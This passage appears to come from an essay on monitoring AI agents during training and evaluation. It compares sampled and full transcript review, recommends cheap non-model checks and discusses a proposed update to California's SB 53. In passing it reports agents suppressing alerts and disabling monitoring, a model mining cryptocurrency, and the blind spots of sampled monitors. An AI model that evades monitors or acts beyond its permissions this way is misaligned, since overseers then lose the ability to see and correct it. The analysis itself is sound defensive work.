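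A smaller developer might want to save money by reading only a random tenth of its runs. This works well for finding out whether a model misbehaves, but poorly for stopping an attack in progress. If 100 runs out of 100,000 contain misconduct, a monitor that catches 90% of the misconduct it reads will almost certainly find at least one case in the sample, and the developer can then examine the rest of the runs. But the monitor has only a 9% chance of catching any particular bad run.

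Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts and missed one incident for months. A developer with little money could read the transcript of every run in which an agent has network access, valuable credentials or the ability to change a model, and a sample of the rest.

Checks that don't use a language model are often cheaper. A firewall, a spending limit or a comparison of the scoring file with a stored copy costs very little per run. Alibaba discovered ROME's mining with an ordinary security product it already had.

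In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI calls for California to update SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's competitors would then bear the cost of monitoring too, which would weaken the commercial argument for skipping it. But a law that required only monitoring wouldn't have changed the decision of June 27. It would also need to specify who must respond and what they must do.

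Some failures would still occur even with full coverage and a strict pause rule. A monitor may not recognise a new kind of misconduct, and an agent can do serious damage before anyone has time to read an alert. Because agents inside OpenAI have been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off, developers should also make the monitor's settings and records inaccessible to the agent, and pause a run automatically if its monitor stops reporting.
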